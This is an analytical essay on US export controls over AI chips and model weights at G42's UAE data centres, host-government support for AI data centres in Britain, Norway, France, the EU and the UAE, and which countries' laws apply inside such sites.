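In 2024 the companies had not decided how to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was running. One option was a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with restricted access. By November 2025 Microsoft was using its chips in the UAE to offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Running a model this way normally requires a copy of its weights in the building. Microsoft has not said publicly whether it built the vault.

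### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 runs its licensed American chips inside what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security rules and systems for its data centres. G42 says it developed the environment under the guidance of the American and Emirati governments, and that it includes access controls, staff screening, continuous monitoring and the separation of regulated systems from others.

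Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) adds detail, much of it apparently from G42. The computers are physically separate from the cooling system and security cameras, so someone who hacks a camera cannot use it to reach the servers. G42 uses only Western-made hardware, screens customers, staff and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work at the sites. It also monitors computing levels for signs that a customer is training a very large model.

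G42 published these claims while it was trying to get chips, so it had an incentive to make the system sound good. Presight, another G42 company, says the environment was "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, which is vaguer than saying BIS inspected and certified it. The best outside confirmation is a State Department statement in Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), which called the environment "already operational" and tied continued chip access to "demonstrable security compliance". The statement is good evidence that the environment exists, but not that it would stop a capable thief.

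### Which chips do the conditions still cover?

Three months after that statement, BIS exempted G42 from needing a licence for AI chips in the UAE. The conditions on its earlier licence presumably still apply to the chips that arrived under it, but new chips come without those conditions. G42 could therefore have different legal obligations for identical machines in the same building.

Just Security argues that the exemption gave up American oversight, including the licences' limits on Chinese remote access, and that the UAE made no new security commitments in return. BIS points instead to the UAE's existing promise to prevent diversion, which means giving chips, or the use of them, to anyone the United States has not approved.

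The criticism is weaker now than it was in July because the November 2026 rule on remote use also binds G42. The rule restores a limit on large-scale Chinese use of G42's chips, but it does not restore the requirements for guards, audits or staff vetting. Export law has prohibited G42's suppliers throughout this period from going ahead with a sale when they know a violation is likely.

G42 has a practical reason to keep its security system running, because its exemption expires in April 2027 and a lapse could hurt its case if it had to ask BIS for approval again. Morgan Lewis expects the systems that Emirati companies have already built to shape what the US government asks of other companies in the region.

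### The validated end-user programme

The nearest published model for the secret conditions is the data-centre validated end-user programme run by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), under which suppliers can ship to companies BIS has vetted in advance without a separate licence each time. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides which companies qualify, according to BIS. The programme began in autumn 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule added a long list of requirements in January 2025.

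Nobody outside the government and the companies knows how closely G42's licence followed that list. But G42 says its controls align with NIST SP 800-53, the US government catalogue of security measures that the programme is based on.

Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes two kinds of approval in the January 2025 version. Companies from the United States and its closest allies could apply for a "universal" approval covering sites in most of the world. Others could apply for a "national" approval covering one country, but their government first needed an arrangement with Washington. Microsoft would have fitted the universal kind and could have placed no more than 7% of its AI computing in the UAE. G42 would have needed the national kind.

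The detailed version of the requirements was still in the regulations in late August 2026 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*), but BIS presumably removed it when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November. The simpler 2024 version may still be in force. BIS had not publicly named any approved data-centre operator when *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (Crosby and López-Casero, 2024) described the programme, and there is no public sign that it has named one since.

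### How the controls address each risk

The controls address three main risks: someone could take the chips, use them remotely without permission, or copy the model weights. This table compares the programme's requirements, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, with what is public about G42. Everything in the last column comes from G42 or from Semafor's report.

| Control | Programme requirement | Main risk | G42 |
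| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer screening | Customer list for BIS; continuing checks on users | Forbidden remote use | Screens customers |
| Physical security | No windows in server areas; patrols, or alarms with a 15-minute response | Theft of chips | "Physically locked down" sites |
| Network security | Yearly certification to a high US government standard; usage logs | Theft of weights | Controls "aligned with" the same catalogue |
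| Staff vetting | Background checks; programme against insider threats | Theft of weights | Screens staff; employs no Chinese nationals at the sites |
| Chip inventory | Count for every site, twice a year | Theft of chips | Plans continuous tracking |
| Supply chain | No reliance on Chinese AI chips or advanced network equipment; secure shipping | Theft of weights, and of chips in transit | Uses only Western-made hardware |
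| Reports and inspection | Records kept for five years; visits by US officials | All three | Says its systems are auditable |

Guards and inventory counts work well against chip theft, because a rack of 72 GB300s is hard to remove unnoticed. Operators had to report their chips by type and site twice a year, including any they had lost, broken, moved or sold. Shipments needed an unbroken record of who held them, and operators had to report thefts within 30 days. Operators also needed procedures to prevent "seizure of chips", which is an unusual requirement for a private company because the host government is the body most able to seize them.

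Forbidden remote use is harder to detect because the chips stay where they should be. A Chinese developer could rent them through a shell company with an Emirati address, and guards at the site would not notice. The programme relied on customer checks and usage logs. It also barred approved operators from training the largest AI models outside the United States and 18 close allies unless BIS gave permission. OpenAI could have used a site in Abu Dhabi to answer users' questions, but would have needed permission to train its next model there.

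The strictest rules protected model weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model anywhere. Operators had to keep the weights of the most advanced models on devices that held no other organisation's data, and to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If that limit still allowed someone to extract the weights within six months, the connection had to be a narrow interface, such as one that accepts questions and returns answers.

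A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy that in six months at about one megabit per second, which is slower than most home broadband. In practice, almost every connection fast enough to be useful would have needed a narrow interface.

For data centres outside the allied countries, the programme allowed these weights only where a company from the United States or one of those allies owned or operated the site. A site that G42 both owned and operated would not have qualified. Stargate UAE probably would have, since OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it in G42's building, although nobody has said that the partners chose this arrangement to meet the old standard.

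The programme and G42 use different criteria to exclude staff. The programme told operators to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country, and to vet more closely anyone who had worked for a company based in one. G42's reported ban is based on nationality, so it would not exclude a British engineer who had worked at a Chinese state laboratory, as the programme's rule would, though G42's other screening might.

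### Who checks?

Before a shipment, the exporter (Nvidia or a server maker) has to establish who will receive and use the chips, and it can break the law by ignoring signs of diversion. It sees much less after delivery. Microsoft, by contrast, sends chips to its own data centres, so it is responsible for both the export and what happens afterwards.

The provider does most of the daily checking. It controls physical access, keeps the logs, screens customers and counts the chips. Under the programme it also had to tell BIS if it failed to meet a requirement. Self-reporting takes few resources and can be very detailed, but it works badly if the provider's own managers are breaking the rules.

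Outside auditors were meant to cover part of that gap. Each year, an accredited firm with experience of certifying cloud services for sensitive US government data had to confirm that the data centre met the security standard. These audits show whether the controls exist and work, but they are less suited to finding out who really owns a customer.

American officials can visit the data centres in person. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* required applicants to the programme to agree to on-site reviews. BIS also posts export control officers abroad, including in the UAE, to check on foreign buyers. It had only 12 of these officers worldwide in June 2025 and was seeking funding to bring the total to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). There is no public count of visits to G42's or Microsoft's data centres.

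The Emirati government also monitors sensitive trade and works with BIS. It has powers that an American officer lacks, such as searching a warehouse or stopping a shipment at the port. But G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is the country's national security adviser, so an Emirati official who found a serious violation there would be reporting on a company led by one of the most powerful people in the state. I would not count the government as an independent check on G42, though it could be a useful one on smaller companies.

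### How do chip location checks work?

The programme asked national applicants how they would show that their chips had not left the approved country, and suggested measuring "ping times to nearby secure servers". A ping measures how long a short message takes to reach another machine and bring back a reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 kilometres between the two machines.

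If a trusted server in Abu Dhabi gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the machine that replied is no more than 200 kilometres away. A machine in Shanghai, over 6,000 kilometres away, would take at least 60 milliseconds to reply. An operator can delay a reply but cannot speed up the signal, so the reply time gives a reliable upper limit on the distance.

An ordinary ping does not identify the chip, however. A cheap computer in Abu Dhabi could answer in place of a chip that was in Shanghai. To prevent this, the chip has to sign its reply with a secret key that is built into the hardware and very hard to extract.

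Slow replies are ambiguous too. A reply that takes 3 milliseconds could come from a chip in Iran, whose coast is about 230 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, or from a chip in the UAE connected by a roundabout cable route. Measurements from several servers can narrow down the location. A chip that does not reply at all may be broken, switched off or on a ship, so someone has to check in person.

Even a perfect location check can show only whether a chip has moved, not who is using it, what it is running or whether someone has copied the model weights.

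G42 has announced an "intent" to build a more ambitious system called a "Common Operating Picture". It would continuously show where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, with cryptographic records of how much work they do. If American officials could check those records independently, the system would cover remote use as well as location. In spring 2026 the State Department said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the idea.

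### Can outsiders judge secret terms?

Critics of the licences object that outsiders cannot tell how rigorous the supposedly "rigorous" requirements are. As early as May 2024, Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the executive branch had still not given Congress a comprehensive briefing on the Microsoft–G42 agreement. Microsoft says it consulted members of Congress from both parties while drafting the agreement and changed it in response. Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft could have consulted selected members without the government briefing Congress.

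Supporters of Gulf exports have also asked for more openness. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman urged the Commerce Department to publish the requirements. He argued that chipmakers and data-centre operators needed to know them before investing, and that publishing them would hold every partner to the same standard.

I think secrecy is justified for the security plan of a particular building, but not for the standard the building has to meet. The usual reasons given for secrecy are that licences contain commercial information and that security plans would help an attacker. But the validated end-user requirements specify a 15-minute alarm response without revealing any site's guard rota. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also sets out the conditions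 for some chip sales to China, so the public can read more about the conditions for selling H200s to China than about those for sending GB300s to Abu Dhabi.

### Does BIS have enough inspectors?

BIS says it needs more people, and for the 2027 financial year it asked for money to add 290 export-enforcement staff, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said new agents would pay for themselves through fines. Kessler told a House committee in July that BIS was fulfilling its mission "more strongly than ever" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). At the same hearing, he called the enforcement unit overburdened and defended a request for another $215 million, Legis1 reports.

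The bureau may have problems besides money. In *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, blamed much of the bureau's "dysfunction" on political leaders who distrusted and sidelined career staff. She is a political opponent of the administration, but inspecting an AI data centre does require experienced staff.

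The shortage of inspectors probably matters less in Abu Dhabi than elsewhere. Inspectors who trace smuggled chips have to follow many small shipments through resellers in several countries, but G42's chips are in a few very large buildings. The 35,000 GB300s in its November 2025 licence would fill about 490 racks, which one person could count in a day and compare with the inventory.

Counting racks only shows whether chips are missing. Finding a hidden Chinese customer requires tracing company ownership and comparing it with the usage logs, and judging how well model weights are protected requires testing the network. BIS's 2025 budget request included $6 million for specialised engineers and technical experts. I expect a few of them would be more useful at sites like G42's than a much larger number of general inspectors. Both groups will have less to enforce there as chips that need no licence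 replace those that came with conditions.

### Did crypto investments compromise the approvals?

The ethical objection concerns Sheikh Tahnoon's stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump and Witkoff families' cryptocurrency company. The stake cost about half a billion dollars, according to Just Security. MGX, which he chairs, also used World Liberty's digital currency, USD1, for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

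USD1 is a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of one dollar. The issuer of a stablecoin normally invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as nobody redeemed the tokens.

The July 2026 rule then helped both of Sheikh Tahnoon's companies. It exempted G42 and, in one sentence, promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX. The rule in the Federal Register explains at length why the UAE deserved better treatment but gives no reason for singling out MGX. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule and its possible security risks.

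The approvals also have explanations unrelated to cryptocurrency. The Biden administration had already named the UAE a Major Defense Partner, encouraged Microsoft's investment in G42 and approved chip exports. The UAE later supported the United States in the war with Iran and promised large investments in American data centres. Morgan Lewis notes that MGX still needs a licence for each transaction.

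The approval for Saudi Arabia's Humain in November 2025 covered the same number of chips as G42's, and the conditions were described in the same way. This is weak evidence that the stake in World Liberty was not decisive, since G42 might otherwise have been expected to get better terms. In July 2026 only the UAE received the exemption, which fits the suspicion of favouritism as well as the official explanation about defence and the war.

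None of this shows that the financial tie changed any decision. Publishing the licence terms would let outsiders test this better by checking whether G42's conditions were weaker than Humain's or became weaker after the investment.

### Why are there no such conditions in Europe?

American licence conditions apply only to sites that need a licence. Nscale's European sites do not need one, so the company can install chips there for Microsoft without promising BIS any guards, audits or inventories. Its tenants can require the same protections in their contracts, and probably do, but BIS then has no licence to revoke, and the tenant decides what is sufficient.

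The AI Diffusion Rule would have offered a licence exemption to buyers in closely allied countries, including Norway and Britain, if they signed a promise not to pass the chips on or let certain foreign companies train advanced models on them. BIS would have received a copy of the promise for orders above the equivalent of about 4,200 GB300s. Sites storing the weights of the most advanced models would also have had to meet the programme's standards for physical security, network security and staff vetting.

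The difference between Europe and the Gulf makes sense for chips, which American officials consider less likely to be stolen or diverted in Norway than in the UAE. It makes less sense for model weights, because if a lab runs the same model in Narvik and Abu Dhabi, either copy is equally useful to a thief. American export rules have only ever imposed security conditions on the site in Abu Dhabi.

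## What do host governments give, and what do they get?

Britain has offered data-centre developers faster planning decisions, priority for grid connections and cheaper electricity, but little direct funding. Abu Dhabi has gone much further. Its state-linked investors hold shares in both G42 and OpenAI, G42's main American tenant. No published agreement reserves a specific amount of computing for domestic users at any site that Nscale, Fluidstack or G42 has planned for a frontier lab.

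This table covers only what governments and state-linked investors have provided or promised. It excludes private investment plans, which are easy to mistake for public support because ministers often announce the two together. "None known" means there is no public sign of such support.

| Support | UK | Norway | France | EU | UAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsement | Nscale's projects, 2025 | No formal agreement known | Memorandum with Fluidstack, February 2025 | None known for these providers | Presidential unveiling of the campus, May 2025 |
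| Planning and grid | Priority for growth zones, November 2025, and "strategic" sites, October 2026 | No special priority known | List of 35 suitable sites, February 2025 | Proposed law | Terms not public |
| Land | Protection from competing uses | None known; Aker supplied the Narvik land | Sites belonging to the state power company, 2025 | None known | Ten-square-mile campus; price not public |
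| Cheap power | Up to £24 off per megawatt-hour, from April 2027 | No special price known | No special price known | None known | Price not public |
| Public purchasing | Up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030 | None known | None known | €180 million cloud contract, April 2026 | OpenAI services, November 2026; price not public |
| Loans or other finance | Under consideration, with no sum | None known | None known | €20 billion fund for gigafactories, announced February 2025 | None known apart from equity |
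| State equity | None known in Nscale | None known in Nscale | None known in Fluidstack | None known | Mubadala in G42; MGX in Khazna, April 2025 |

### Britain's AI Growth Zones

*Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, says the British government has designated five AI Growth Zones, each able to support more than 500 megawatts of data centres. The main benefit is faster access to electricity, because speculative projects hold up the queue for grid connections. Under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), a zone gets priority for capacity that becomes free when another project leaves the queue. The grid operator can also reserve capacity for the zone at a particular connection point. The department says the full package of measures could bring power to a site up to five years sooner.

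Data centres in some zones are also due to get an electricity discount from April 2027, worth up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. A 500-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would use about 4.4 million megawatt-hours, so a £24 discount would save it £105 million. The department puts the maximum saving at £80 million, which implies that the site would draw about three-quarters of its capacity on average. At that level of use, a site of the same size in the North East would save about £47 million.

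The department says other customers will not pay for the discount. Scottish wind farms sometimes produce more electricity than the grid can carry south, which adds to the cost of running the system. A data centre nearby can use some of the surplus. But data centres also run on calm days, so the saving will depend on how much of their demand coincides with a surplus. The government plans to review the scheme in 2030.

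Even the largest discount, £24 per megawatt-hour, looks too small to change where a frontier lab puts its chips. Powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States, according to the Social Market Foundation, a think tank cited by Clark and colleagues. The discount would close that gap only if the British price were £32 per megawatt-hour, and it is far higher.

The direct grants are smaller still. The government has promised up to £5 million per zone to encourage local use of AI, and £4.5 million for a national team of planning experts. Together these come to less than £30 million for all five zones, while one large site in Scotland could gain £80 million a year from the discount. Two public finance bodies, the National Wealth Fund and UK Export Finance, are "ready to explore" projects in the zones, but the department gave no sum.

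By contrast, *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?*, by Parliament's science office, POST, gives the government's figure for planned investment in the zones as £28.2 billion. Such figures can include money that nobody has committed. In September 2025, for example, the government said the North East zone would attract up to £20 billion. The anti-corruption charity Spotlight on Corruption learned through a freedom of information request that this was an official estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, according to EuropeanPowell's *Zoned by the Applicants* (2026). EuropeanPowell, a blogger who advised on the charity's research, adds that ten data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the government announced the zone.

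The same zone was to host part of Stargate UK, Nscale's paused project with OpenAI, at a business park near Newcastle. OpenAI's first 8,000 chips would have needed about 23 megawatts. At £14 per megawatt-hour, the discount would have been worth at most £2.8 million a year. The site would have cost roughly $700 million by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. OpenAI gave energy costs as one reason for the pause, but the zone's discount would barely have reduced them.

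### Jobs and local taxes

The zones may do more for local councils than for local employment. For 25 years, English councils will keep all the growth in business rates (a tax on commercial property) from their zones. The department expects this to bring in £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site, or £125 million to £250 million over the full period. This is a concession from the Treasury to the council, since the data centre pays the tax either way.

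The UK government forecasts 15,000 jobs across the five zones, according to POST, and promised 3,450 in North Wales alone in a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament. But a finished data centre employs few people. Clark and colleagues report that a £10 billion campus at Blyth, in Northumberland, should directly create 400 full-time jobs on site, or one for every £25 million invested. The government's forecast works out at one job for every £1.9 million. It presumably includes jobs in construction and at other companies, many of which will last only until the data centres are built.

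### What does the Data Centre Covenant add?

The British government published new terms for supporting data centres on 28 October 2026, ten days after the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had left Loughton. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) gives a target of 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2030. The country now has about 2 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds. The government offers extra help to "strategic" sites that pass five tests.

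The UK data centre covenant offers help that closely fits Loughton's grid problem. The government will help strategic projects take over pre-2030 grid connections held by other developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026). "Exceptionally strategic" projects may generate their own power until a connection is ready. The government has not yet defined "strategic", so it is unclear whether Loughton will qualify.

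To qualify, a developer has to cover the energy costs it creates, agree a plan for investing in the local community, and meet environmental standards. For example, a new site's total electricity use should be no more than 1.3 times what its computers use. Under the fourth test, which covers jobs and suppliers, the most important sites should make a "meaningful contribution" to British AI hardware. Nscale would find that difficult, because Nvidia is its only GPU supplier and Microsoft and Anthropic have ordered Nvidia chips. It might have to buy British networking or cooling equipment instead.

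Under the fifth test, the one that bears on sovereignty, data centres should give the National Health Service and other public services secure access to computing. They should also share relevant information with the government and take part in exercises on which services to put first in an emergency. This is the closest any British policy has come to claiming a share of private AI capacity, but it sets no amount, price or deadline.

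Critics doubt that the government can enforce any of this. Kat Jones, who coordinates campaigns against data centres in Scotland, described the covenant as "completely lacking in teeth" (Alexander, 2026). It is voluntary, and Bot Mutiny found no penalty for failing a test. This weakness matters less for a project like Loughton, where the government might be able to stop construction by refusing to help with a grid connection. Once the site has power, the government will have much less to withhold. If ministers want computing for hospitals, they need to put that requirement in writing before they help with the connection.

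### The technology agreement with the United States

Nscale made its largest British announcements during President Trump's state visit in September 2025, when the British and American governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal. The deal is a memorandum of understanding on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes it as informal. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* describes joint work with "tangible benefits" for both countries' citizens. The American government also presented the deal as an export programme. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack" (White House, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, 2025).

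Technology companies announced £31 billion of private investment alongside the agreement. The law firm Macfarlanes' *Data centres at the intersection of sovereignty and innovation* lists £22 billion from Microsoft, £5 billion from Google and £1.5 billion from the American neocloud CoreWeave. Microsoft's £22 billion included the supercomputer planned for Loughton. Microsoft has since reportedly left the site, and it has not said whether it will spend that money elsewhere in Britain.

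The United States suspended the agreement three months later. British officials said the United States had been pressing for concessions in unrelated areas of trade, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Talks resumed in February 2026, but Kirkwood reports that the two sides still disagree about online safety rules and Britain's 2% tax on the revenues of large digital companies. Campaigners fear the British government will give up the tax to save the deal.

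The United States used the technology agreement to seek concessions from Britain, which might have hoped that hosting American computing would give it some influence in Washington. The suspension had little visible effect on the data centres, since Loughton and Stargate UK stalled for other reasons.

### Norway and France

Norway has attracted and kept a large tenant with much less visible support. Private companies supplied the land and the loans at Narvik. Public bodies still profit, because the state and local authorities own about nine-tenths of Norway's hydropower capacity. When a data centre buys more electricity, much of the money goes to these public owners, whoever the tenant is.

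The Norwegian government has no known right to use the chips or veto a tenant. When Microsoft took over OpenAI's planned capacity at Narvik, there was no public sign that the change needed government approval. The energy regulator has threatened to fine Nscale over the missing waste-heat analysis, but providing one is an ordinary legal duty. Britain's covenant also includes supplying waste heat to local users, but only as a condition of extra help.

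France tried harder to attract investors. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the UAE for a large campus. The government published a list of 35 suitable sites, and the state-owned power company EDF offered developers some of its land. The campus that Fluidstack reportedly abandoned was part of this campaign. France had apparently put no public money into the project, but it also had no visible way to hold Fluidstack to its promise.

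### The EU's gigafactories

The European Commission plans to put public money into the machines themselves. At the same Paris summit, it announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, which are public–private data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, the same number Nscale originally targeted for Narvik. At 2.9 kilowatts a chip, each gigafactory would need about 290 megawatts and cost nearly $9 billion by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. The Commission later spoke of building up to five. Divided equally among five, the fund would provide €4 billion for each, or roughly half the cost.

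A government that puts that much money into a project can ask for computing time in return. The founding regulation for the EU's public supercomputers already gives the Union access in proportion to its share of the cost. If the gigafactories work the same way, a public body that pays for a third of the machine will get a third of the time, which it can allocate to universities or start-ups. The Commission intends the gigafactories mainly for European developers and researchers, so they would compete with Nscale's sites for chips and power more than support them.

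The EU is also preparing a Cloud and AI Development Act. The law firm BCLP's *If you build it will they come* places it among measures to reduce the EU's reliance on non-EU suppliers. A rule that favoured EU companies could disadvantage Nscale as well as Microsoft, because Nscale is British, even though its Sines site is in the EU.

### Abu Dhabi invests in the landlord and the tenant

Emirati state-linked investors own parts of the companies on both sides of the lease at Stargate UAE. MGX is a shareholder in Khazna, has been an investor in OpenAI since October 2024, and has invested in OpenAI's competitors xAI and Anthropic. It was also one of the first backers of the American Stargate programme. The companies have rarely published the size of MGX's stakes.

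These holdings may grow, as funds from the region are reportedly discussing a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, even the full $30 billion would buy only about 6% of the company. A shareholder of that size might get regular financial information or negotiate for a board seat, but could not decide where OpenAI runs its models. But the investment would give OpenAI a strong reason to stay on good terms with Abu Dhabi.

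Abu Dhabi's government is also becoming an OpenAI customer. OpenAI signed four agreements there on 2 November 2026, according to *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under one, officials are using OpenAI's models to check permit applications against government rules, starting with food imports. Mubadala will use AI to analyse investments. Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, has a five-year agreement to bring the models to Emirati businesses and schools.

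The permit service runs on chips inside the UAE, which makes it the clearest example among these countries of a host government using frontier AI on local machines. The first Stargate UAE buildings were unfinished when OpenAI signed the agreements, so the service must have been using another data centre and does not depend on the new campus. There is no public information on how many chips it uses or whether the government would keep access in a shortage.

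### Has any government reserved capacity?

The most explicit published reservation of computing capacity is in the May 2025 announcement of the Abu Dhabi campus, and it mainly favours American cloud companies. The Emirati company G42 was reportedly allotted 20% of the UAE's chip imports. This was a large share, but it did not guarantee computing for Emirati hospitals or universities, because G42 could rent all of it to foreign customers that the American rules allow.

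*Delivering AI Growth Zones* has no clause reserving computing for British users, although it justifies the zones partly by the need to protect sensitive data and cope with global shocks. The UK Government's *UK Compute Roadmap* does guarantee access to computing for two public bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, but under a separate programme of public computing. The government has pledged up to £2 billion for that programme by 2030, according to the law firm SHMA's *Challenges in the UK's data centre revolution*. If it spent the full £2 billion on new data centres, it would get about 90 megawatts at Epoch AI's typical cost, or 1.5% of the 6 gigawatts it wants. In practice it would get less, because the money also has to cover other costs.

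A government would find it difficult to reserve computing at a site that has already been leased. If the British government wanted 5% of a site that Microsoft had rented in full, Nscale could not hand over the chips unless somebody compensated Microsoft or a law overrode the contract. Reserving the 5% before Nscale signed the lease would be easier, and a government is in the best position to do that while the developer still needs planning permission or power.

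None of the European governments is known to have a seat on the board of Nscale or Fluidstack, or a say in who may rent from them. The UAE has more influence through Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, whereas a British minister would have to rely on persuasion or the law.

### Can a promoter also be a regulator?

Supporters of state backing can argue that it gives officials a close view of the industry. A government that helps a project with land and power learns about its finances and timetable, and can ask for something in return. Each British growth zone has an account manager and a taskforce that brings together developers, utilities and officials. The covenant would add annual reports on a strategic site's energy and water use.

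So far the British record gives this argument little support. After the government had promoted Loughton for more than a year, the site still lacked power. For the North East site, the government presented an estimate of the investment needed as investment the zone would attract. Officials may have learned more about these projects from their close contact with developers, but this did not make the public announcements more accurate.

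The argument against promising a project is that ministers will then find it hard to judge it impartially. In Britain this conflict is built into the planning system. The Secretary of State decides data centre applications made through the national route for major infrastructure, and can take over others from local councils. The government already tells councils in England, through national policy, to give "substantial weight" to the need for data centres. Under the covenant, the minister for AI will chair the "Ministerial Control Centre" responsible for speeding up strategic projects.

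Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) examined whom ministers and senior officials met between July 2024 and June 2026. Businesses and their trade associations accounted for 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups about data centres. AI companies hired 38 ministers and senior civil servants over the same period. Ministers met no environmental organisations and only two community groups, and they met both groups after choosing those communities' areas as growth zones.

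The 84% figure is not very damaging by itself, because a government that wants companies to build data centres has to talk to them. The timing of the community meetings is more serious, because people cannot influence a decision ministers have already made. The government held no national consultation on the zones, but the charity notes that Germany, Canada and Ireland consulted the public on their data-centre strategies. A spokesperson replied that data centres should "deliver benefits for the communities that host them", and the government says it welcomes environmental groups' views, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Datacentre Policy* (2026).

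Lobbying has also grown quickly. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) counted 42 AI-related contacts with British and Scottish politicians in 2022, which implies more than 450 three years later. Some of that growth would have happened anyway as AI became a larger industry, and the number of contacts does not show whether any of them changed a decision.

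Norway's regulator threatened Nscale with a fine while the company was building one of the country's best-known AI projects. The issue was small, and this one case doesn't show that Norway would be as firm about something that mattered more to Microsoft. In Abu Dhabi, by contrast, even a small fine for G42 would be awkward because of Sheikh Tahnoon's position.

Parliament has started to examine the British programme. The House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee took evidence on data centres from the industry and campaigners in June 2026 (*Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK*, 2026), but its inquiry is about sustainability, not who gets to use the computing. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, does not appear to have published a report on the growth zones. Private investment pledges are largely outside its remit,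 and the public grants are small by its standards. The electricity discount will be a better subject for an audit, because officials will have to work out how much each site receives and whether the savings to the grid cover the discount.

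## Whose law applies inside the data centre?

Several countries' laws apply at once. At a Norwegian site that Nscale runs for Microsoft, Norwegian law governs the building, its security and the handling of personal data. British law governs Nscale as a company. American law lets a US court order Microsoft to hand over customers' data from the site, even though the site is in Norway and a British company runs it.

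### On what grounds can a state claim authority?

A government can base its claim on where the data centre is, or on a link with one of the companies or products inside it. At Nscale's Narvik site, the grounds would work like this:

| Ground | State | What the state can mainly do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location of the site | Norway | Inspect the building, set security rules, seize equipment, enforce data protection law |
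| Provider's place of incorporation | UK | Regulate Nscale and order it to produce records it controls |
| Tenant's nationality | US | Order Microsoft to hand over data or stop serving someone |
| Stock-exchange listing | US, once Nscale lists in New York | Require accurate accounts and disclosures to investors |
| Origin of the chips | US | Restrict who receives or uses them |

Only Norway's claim allows officials to enter the building, because international law forbids a state to send its police into another country without permission. But a state can order a company under its jurisdiction to do something abroad, and punish the company at home if it refuses. Microsoft would therefore find it hard to ignore an American order, wherever the machines are.

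In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans*. Anthropic could not identify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer worldwide. Because the order was addressed to an American company, hosting the models in a European data centre would not have protected their users.

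A stock-exchange listing is a weaker basis for American jurisdiction, because American courts have held that a New York listing alone does not make a foreign company answerable there for everything it does. A listing does bring disclosure duties. Nscale filed the prospectus form that American companies normally use, so it will probably also have to report cyber incidents to investors within four business days of judging them material. Nscale's sites in Texas and West Virginia give American courts a stronger claim to authority over it than its listing does. If Fluidstack has moved its headquarters to New York, as reported, American courts would clearly have authority over it.

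American export rules, which follow the chips, restrict who may use them but give no right to read what is on them.

### What do host countries require of a data centre?

Host-country rules are mostly about keeping data centres secure and running, and about protecting personal data. This was their status in late 2026:

| Rules | Status | Who registers? | Who reports? | Who admits inspectors? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
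| EU network-security directive (NIS2) | In force, through national laws | Cloud and data-centre companies | The same companies, within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident | The same companies |
| Data protection law (GDPR), EU and Norway | In force | Nobody, in general | Whoever decides how the data is used, normally within 72 hours of learning of a breach | Any company handling personal data |
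| EU Cloud and AI Development Act | Proposed | Cloud companies seeking public-sector customers | Recognised companies, if their circumstances change | Cloud companies and their auditors |
| European Commission's cloud sovereignty criteria | In use for purchasing | Nobody; bidders supply evidence | No general duty | No general duty |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law in late November | Data-centre operators above a size limit | The same operators, within 24 hours | The same operators |
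| Norway's Electronic Communications Act | In force since January 2025 | Data-centre operators | The same operators, after serious incidents | The same operators |
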